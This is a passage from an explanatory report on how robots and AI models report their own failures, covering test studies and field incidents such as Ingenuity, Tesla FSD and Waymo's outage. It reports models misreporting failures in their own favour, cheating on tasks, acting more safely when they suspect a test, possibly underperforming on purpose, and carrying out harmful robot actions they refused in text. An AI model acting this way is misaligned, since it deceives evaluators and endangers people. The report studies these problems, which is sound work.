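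Traces are limited evidence. Alt could read them in full for the open-weight models, but only as summaries for Claude Fable 5.2 and hardly at all for the GPT models. Alt also cites research showing that traces don't always reflect a model's reasoning, so a trace that contradicts the report is stronger evidence than one that agrees with it. A plausible trace also doesn't show that the model was right. In 23 of Astra's failures on another RoboMME task, its notes specified when it meant to press a button, but Jedlicki and colleagues didn't check those notes against the position of the moving cube.

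Repeating a question about the same images can also help, because a model that changes its answer is probably unsure of what they show. In *RUIBench*, the agents' own images were usually enough to reveal a false claim, but an agent that makes one isn't necessarily dishonest, since it may never have examined the images for signs of failure. A changed answer also doesn't prove that the first one was wrong. When Huang and colleagues had the small model Qwen-27B review its answers to 18 spatial questions in the arena, it corrected one wrong answer and changed two right ones to wrong. Reviews of finished code had a similar weakness, as models stayed overconfident after inspecting it.

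A third kind of evidence is the direction of the errors. The delivery robot in the example misreported 28 of its 40 failures but only one of its 60 successes, so nearly all its errors made it look better. Random misperception would not produce that pattern, but other innocent causes could. If the final image is too blurred to show whether the delivery succeeded, and the robot usually succeeds, "delivered" is the best guess every time, and every wrong guess favours the robot. Claiming success can also be a habit. *Done, But Not Sure* found agents that reported success after making no progress, and notes that they may have misjudged the scene or used the report as their default way to end an attempt. Their behaviour alone couldn't show which of these explanations was right.

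An evaluator could separate these causes by changing which answer is favourable. Every run of the office scenario would use the same route and camera images, but the robot would be permitted to enter the office in half the runs and forbidden in the other half. Suppose the model reports entering in 95% of the permitted runs and 40% of the forbidden ones. Poor vision can't explain the difference, because the images are the same. The evaluator would still have to check that the instruction hadn't changed what the model paid attention to, for example by first asking it to describe the rooms it had passed through and then asking whether it had broken a rule.

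### What models say in text and do with a robot

A model's text answers about what it would do, or how it would report a failure, may not match its actions, so asking may not be a reliable way for a developer to save time. The Claude models, for example, answered hypothetical questions better than they acted. Two larger experiments found a similar gap between text and action in safety, and ROSWORLD found one in skill.

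*SayDo* tested six models on 11 laboratory and kitchen tasks in which the instruction is harmless in itself but something in the scene makes it dangerous to follow. For instance, a person might ask the robot to move a knife when the only free space is a child's toy box. Each model received the same information in six settings, from a chat question about an imagined robot to control of a simulated arm. The share of attempts with a dangerous action rose from 14% in chat to 47% in the simulator, and from 2% to 80% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

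In 73% of the unsafe attempts, the model had flagged the hazard before acting, so failure to notice the danger explains only some of them. That figure was 90% when the model gave a single answer or plan and 55% when it controlled the robot step by step. After first declining, models went ahead under pressure from the operator in 22% of step-by-step attempts, compared with 10% in chat.

*Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (Sun, Leet and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on five harmful instructions, such as putting a can of compressed air on a burner. The models refused 73% of the requests in text and 19% when they commanded the position of a simulated gripper. Six of them then controlled a physical robot in the same way and refused 18% of 612 attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol refused every request in text and none on the physical robot. In text it wrote "I will not stab the baby doll", but when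 it had the same list of objects and controlled the simulated arm, it attempted the stab every time.

The two studies' results differ on which models have the problem. In *SayDo*, only the three open-weight models showed the increase, and GPT-6 Astra acted unsafely in at most 10% of attempts in any setting. Sun and colleagues found that every model they tested, including Astra, refused less often when it controlled a robot. The studies used different tasks and controls. *SayDo* offers ready-made skills such as "pour", while Sun and colleagues' main tests required gripper positions. Rates of refusal and unsafe action are also different measures, because a model that doesn't refuse may still fail to carry out the harmful action.

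Sun and colleagues sorted the failures on the physical robot into four kinds, which would also work for classifying false reports. A model may be unsure what an object is. It may misidentify the object, as two models did when they described the doll as a bag. It may recognise the object but not infer the consequences. Claude Fable 5.1 read the labels on the bleach and ammonia in 21 of 22 attempts, then poured in 18 of those 21. Finally, a model may understand the action but not treat it as wrong. A better camera could help with the first two kinds, but not when the model has already read the labels.

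### When the model suspects a test

All of these figures come from tests, and some models behave differently when they recognise a test. In early versions of *SayDo*, models that met a hazard straight away often suspected a test, so Alt put one or two ordinary tasks before each dangerous one. Models still voiced this suspicion in 19% of attempts with a single answer or plan and 6% of attempts with step-by-step control, counting only attempts with a readable trace.

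DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which accounted for most of these cases, acted unsafely in 24% of attempts when it suspected a test and 39% when it didn't. The suspicion may not have caused the whole difference, because it was more common in the single-answer settings, where models were safer anyway. In one attempt it had the opposite effect, and the model poured the dangerous mixture because it reasoned that the test probably called for it.

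Telling a model it is being tested gives more direct evidence. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a software task that tempts models to cheat, saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. The author calls these quick results tentative.

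An experiment with a simulated robot had a similar result. In *We Gave Five AIs a Robot, a Package and a Gun* (Kezin, hronir and Chua, 2026), models controlled an armed delivery robot that came across a man beating a warehouse worker. According to a Romanian news report, *Cinci modele de inteligență artificială au primit un robot, un colet* (2026), GPT-5.6 shot the attacker in seven of ten runs when its only instruction was to deliver the package, and in one of ten when told the scene was a simulation. Even with so few runs, a difference this large would be unlikely to arise by chance (*p* ≈ 0.02).

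If a robot reports its failures more accurately when it suspects a test, its test record can understate how often it misreports them elsewhere. Suppose it misreports 7% of its failures when it suspects a test and 34% when it doesn't. If it suspects a test in one test attempt out of five, the evaluator measures 0.2 × 7% + 0.8 × 34%, or about 29%. If it suspects one every time, the evaluator measures 7%. In a building where it never suspects a test, the rate is 34%. Running more test attempts narrows the confidence interval but doesn't remove this bias. A model could also deliberately underperform in a test, making its measured ability too low.

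A model may suspect that it is being tested without saying so in what it writes. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses an audit of Claude Mythos 5.2 in which investigators examined the model's internal activity. They linked awareness of a test to a choice the model made in 43% of the transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema points out that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how large the effect was or whether it made the behaviour better or worse.

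To measure how open checking affects a delivery robot's reports, an evaluator could check some deliveries openly and others without notice, using a scale hidden under the table for the unannounced checks. Both groups should be ordinary jobs from the same building, chosen at random. If the robot misreported 7% of its failures in one group and 34% in the other, about 35 failures in each group would usually be enough to detect the difference.

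## Comparing self-reports with what happened in the field

Evaluators choose which faults to test, but faults in the field are unplanned, and several often occur at once, so accounts of real incidents are worth reading alongside test results. For each incident, it helps to ask what the machine sensed, what it reported or failed to report, who could act on the report in time, and what happened next.

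| Case | Sensed | Reported | Who could act | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ingenuity, a NASA helicopter on Mars, January 2024 | Smooth sand with too few features to track | Trouble on the flight before; a loss of features on the last one | In flight, only its own software | A hard landing and broken blades |
| Tesla cars using driver assistance, nine crashes | Camera views spoiled by glare or dust | Nothing, or an alert just before impact | The driver | One of the crashes was fatal |
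| Waymo's driverless cars, December 2025 | Traffic lights without power | Many requests for confirmation | Remote staff | A backlog and blocked streets |
| Mars rover route planned with Claude, December 2025 | Images from orbit and slope data | A proposed route | Engineers, before the drive | Two completed drives |

### Ingenuity's last flight

Ingenuity flew 72 times on Mars, although NASA had planned at most five flights. In NASA's *Surviving an In-Flight Anomaly*, chief pilot Håvard Grip explains how it navigated. Motion sensors measured acceleration and rotation, and the software added these up to estimate position, speed and tilt. Small errors accumulate in such a sum, so the software also used a downward-facing camera that took 30 pictures a second. For each picture, it predicted where features from the previous pictures should appear, found where they were, and used the difference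 to correct its estimate.

The method suited the flat, pebbly ground of the first flights. On 22 December 2023, Flight 70 crossed the widest stretch of nearly featureless sand the helicopter had yet flown over, according to *Ingenuity's View of Sand Ripples During Flight 70* (2024) from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which built the helicopter. SpaceNews reported that JPL engineers later said navigation was "starting to struggle" on that flight but was still within past experience. On Flight 71, the same trouble triggered an emergency landing. Ingenuity touched down with a sideways speed of about 2.5 metres per second, five times what its designers had allowed for, but it didn't appear to be damaged.

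NASA JPL's *After Three Years on Mars, NASA’s Ingenuity Helicopter Mission Ends* (2024) describes Flight 72, on 18 January 2024, as a short vertical hop to find out where the helicopter was after its emergency landing. It climbed to 12 metres, hovered and began to descend at 19 seconds. At around 20 seconds, the software could no longer find enough features to track. By 32 seconds the helicopter was on the ground and out of contact, and pictures later showed severe damage to its blades. According to NASA JPL's *NASA Performs First Aircraft Accident Investigation on Another World* (2024), navigation errors most likely led to a high sideways speed at touchdown. The helicopter hit the slope of a sand ripple and tipped so abruptly that all four blades snapped.

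A small error could cause this. If the motion sensors were off by 0.05 metres per second squared (a hypothetical figure) and nothing corrected them for the last 12 seconds, the speed estimate would be off by 0.6 metres per second, which is above the design limit of about 0.5 implied by Flight 71.

The system did have a signal of its own failure. Navigation trouble had triggered an emergency landing one flight earlier, and the data from Flight 72 include the loss of features. But the signal was hard to act on. The helicopter's software could do little except land, and landing was the manoeuvre that most needed an accurate speed estimate. Most methods for setting a stopping threshold assume that stopping is safe, which isn't true of an aircraft in the air. People on Earth could act only between flights, because a radio signal takes about nine minutes to travel the 100 million miles Grip mentions,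 and the flight lasted 32 seconds. They chose a brief hop over a longer trip, but the hop still had to end on the same kind of sand.

Flight 6, in May 2021, had a different fault. A glitch lost one picture and put wrong time stamps on all the later ones, so features no longer appeared where the software expected them. The software treated the mismatch as an error in its motion estimate and kept trying to correct it, and the helicopter rolled and pitched by more than 20 degrees. It landed safely partly because the software ignored the camera in the final phase of the descent. A mismatch between prediction and observation shows that something is wrong but doesn't identify the cause. A separate check on the time stamps, like the assumption checkers described earlier, might have found it.

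Even the investigation of Flight 72 leaves some doubt about what broke the blades. Project officials first thought that the blades had struck the ground, but later abandoned that explanation. Grip also told the conference that fatigue, or unseen damage from Flight 71, could have broken them just before touchdown. The team recommended better navigation over bland terrain and more robust handling of telemetry when something goes wrong.

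### Whether Tesla's cars noticed that they couldn't see

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) is a driver-assistance system, so a person must watch the road and be ready to take over. In mid-2021, Tesla began to drop radar and rely on cameras alone. It also added software meant to detect when the cameras' view has degraded and alert the driver. The alert is a self-report, and the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), has been investigating whether it works.

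NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) gives the findings from the first stage, which covered nine crashes, one of them fatal. In these crashes, the system failed to detect common conditions that impaired its cameras, gave no alert until just before impact, or both. Tesla's answers revealed further crashes with the same problem, and in each of those FSD had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. The two failures may be connected. If the software uses the same images to assess visibility and to find other cars, glare could impair both.

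A late alert is little better than none. A driver travelling at 110 km/h who is alerted one second before impact has about 31 metres to notice the alert, understand it and brake.

The driver also has to notice the alert. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), sent to Tesla in July 2026, states that the circumstances of the nine crashes indicate that drivers may not have known that the system could no longer handle the conditions, or that they were responsible for stepping in. The agency also asks why a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. Such a change does not affect the detector's accuracy, but it could make the alert less useful.

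Tesla began developing an improved detection system on 28 June 2024, one day after it submitted a report on the fatal crash of November 2023. Tesla's own analysis found that the improvement might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. The agency is concerned about both the original and updated versions. It also believes it may not know of every relevant crash, because Tesla described limitations in its data and labelling that prevented the company from identifying them uniformly.

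In March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, a stage that doesn't mean the agency has found a defect. The analysis covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles, and NHTSA added six recent incidents that may be related. The investigation was still open in August, when the agency took its latest official step and gave Tesla until 23 September to answer eight of the 24 questions (NHTSA, *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01*, 2026). Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) described the case as under way in October, and a search found no recall or closure by early December.

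In these crashes, the cars mostly didn't detect the problem in time. Crash reports can't show how often the cars detect it in general, because when an alert comes early and the driver slows down, there is no crash to report. The July letter requests the missing information: how many alarms were right and how many were false, how many degraded views the system missed, what confidence value triggers an alert, how long the alert takes, and which conditions the system can't recognise. It also requests information on whether changes meant to reduce needless braking led to more misses, the same trade-off that developers of failure detectors face.

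### Waymo's cars in the San Francisco power cut

Waymo's cars had nearly the opposite problem, because too many of them reported uncertainty at once. On Saturday 20 December 2025, a power failure affected almost a third of San Francisco and knocked out traffic lights. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's driverless cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but occasionally request confirmation first. A "fleet response" team answers these requests, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025).

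The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day. But the requests came in a spike that created a backlog, and some of the resulting delays added to congestion on already overwhelmed streets. Waymo paused its service in the area and directed the cars to pull over, then brought them back to its depots in waves.

The consequences were worse than the company's account suggests. At a later city hearing, summarised by the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA), officials heard that at least three Waymo cars had directly hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on the way to two fires, including the one that caused the power cut. Waymo told the hearing that the surge in requests had also made it slower to answer its hotline for first responders.

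According to a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, some robotaxis waiting in the road were also blocking other robotaxis, so staff might have to free particular cars first. That is hard if the system treats each car's request as independent.

The cars' requests had some justification, because police were directing traffic by hand at some intersections, where following the rule for a four-way stop could be a mistake. But Waymo's account doesn't give the number of requests, the waiting times or how often the staff's answer changed what the car did. If staff nearly always approved the car's plan, the cars were asking too readily. If staff often overruled it, the requests were useful and the problem was that too few people were available to answer them.

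Waymo says it set up the confirmation requests out of caution in its early deployment, and that they worked in smaller outages. It has since begun sending the whole fleet information about regional power cuts so that the cars can cross dark intersections "more decisively", which should reduce the number of requests. It would take outcomes from another power cut to show whether the cars' decisions at those intersections are as good without the requests.

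### How reasonable doubts overload the people who answer

An example with invented numbers shows how quickly a backlog can form. Suppose a company has 600 cars and 10 operators, and each answer takes 30 seconds on average. Together, the operators can answer 20 requests a minute. On an ordinary day, each car sends about one request per hour of driving, for a total of about 10 a minute. If the requests arrive at random, the average wait for an operator is under a second.

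Now the power fails, and each car reaches a dark signal after every 10 minutes of driving and asks each time. With no waiting, that would be 60 requests a minute, three times what the operators can handle. The queue doesn't grow forever, because a car that is already waiting doesn't ask again. If *W* is the average time in minutes that a car stands still for each request, it asks once every 10 + *W* minutes. The queue settles when the cars ask exactly as fast as the operators answer:

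600 / (10 + *W*) = 20, so *W* = 20 minutes.

Each car drives for 10 minutes and then stands still for 20. At any moment, about 400 of the 600 cars are standing at intersections.

No car in this example is badly calibrated. Suppose 5% of the crossings need a person, perhaps because an officer is waving traffic through. A car is then accurate when it reports a 95% chance of crossing correctly, and it may also be right to ask for help if a mistake could injure someone. But the break-even rule for asking assumes that each request adds the same burden, whereas here each new request makes every other car wait longer.

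The company could hire more people, but it would need 30 operators to match the demand, and 20 of them would have little to do on most days. It could instead limit the cars to asking for help at one dark signal in four. That would cut requests to 15 a minute and the average wait to a few seconds. Whether this is safe depends on discrimination. The cars make 3,600 crossings an hour, of which 180 need a person, and they would ask for help at 900. If their confidence ranks the crossings perfectly, the 900 include all 180. If it ranks them no better than chance, the 900 include only 45, and the cars make the other 135 crossings without the help they need.

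A remedy that takes less work is to send all the cars one message about the power cut. They are all uncertain for the same reason, so that message can replace hundreds of separate answers. Waymo's update is meant to do this. Similarly, an operator who sees an officer at one intersection could pass that information on to every car heading there.

The common cause also makes an average rate of requests a poor guide to staffing. Requests caused by unrelated problems, such as a badly parked van or a fallen branch, are spread over the day, but those caused by a power cut arrive together. A delivery company with robots in many buildings could see a similar surge on the first icy morning of the year. One person can keep up with one robot that asks for help in most attempts, as the KnowNo planner did, but not with a hundred. Anyone testing a fleet should therefore estimate how many requests would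 arrive in an hour if every robot met the same fault, and how long the last request in the queue would wait.

### A Mars route planned with Claude

In December 2025, the Perseverance rover on Mars drove routes planned with Anthropic's AI model Claude. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory announced in January 2026 that the rover had covered 210 metres on 8 December and 246 metres two days later. Claude analysed orbital images and slope data, identified hazards such as boulder fields and sand ripples, and proposed waypoints. Before sending the commands to Mars, engineers ran them through a virtual copy of the rover and checked more than 500,000 telemetry variables.

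According to Anthropic's own account, the engineers made minor changes to the route. At one narrow passage, pictures taken from the ground, which Claude hadn't had, showed the sand ripples on both sides more clearly, so the engineers divided that part of the route more finely.

Claude chose the waypoints, but people with better images and a simulation decided whether to drive, so nobody had to rely on Claude's opinion of its own plan. The drives are therefore evidence about the model and the checks together. Both drives succeeded, but with only two attempts, the 95% interval for the true success rate extends down to 16%.

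### Why public records can't give a calibration rate

The public record mostly covers failures and firsts. Crashes, blocked ambulances and broken helicopters lead to investigations, and agencies and companies announce firsts such as the drives on Mars. The ordinary jobs that make up most of a robot's work rarely appear, and a correct warning that made a driver slow down goes unreported.

A warning system's success rate cannot be calculated from incidents alone. Suppose one system encounters 1,000 dangerous situations and warns the driver in time in 990, and nine of the 10 misses end in a crash. Another encounters only 20 and warns in time in 10, and nine of its 10 misses also end in a crash. The public record shows nine crashes for each system, although the first catches 99% of dangerous situations and the second catches half.

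To check calibration, an evaluator also needs the confidence the system stated before each attempt, including successful ones. None of the accounts above contains such a log. Tesla may have something close to one, since the regulator's letter refers to a confidence value that triggers the alert. But a count of alarms and misses alone wouldn't show whether the system's confidence values were calibrated.

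Many accounts of robots in the field omit the robots' self-reports. In November 2026 the Chinese manufacturer Agibot broadcast six of its humanoid robots working a 24-hour shift in a Shanghai convenience store. They completed 1,730 tasks, including 683 greetings and 147 coffees, according to NDTV (2026). The robot assigned to cleaning came across a full rubbish bin on its route, left the store and failed to return to its position. NDTV's article doesn't mention whether the robot signalled that it was lost, asked anyone for help or logged the job as done. It also gives the number of tasks completed but not the number attempted, so there is no published success rate to compare with a robot's confidence.
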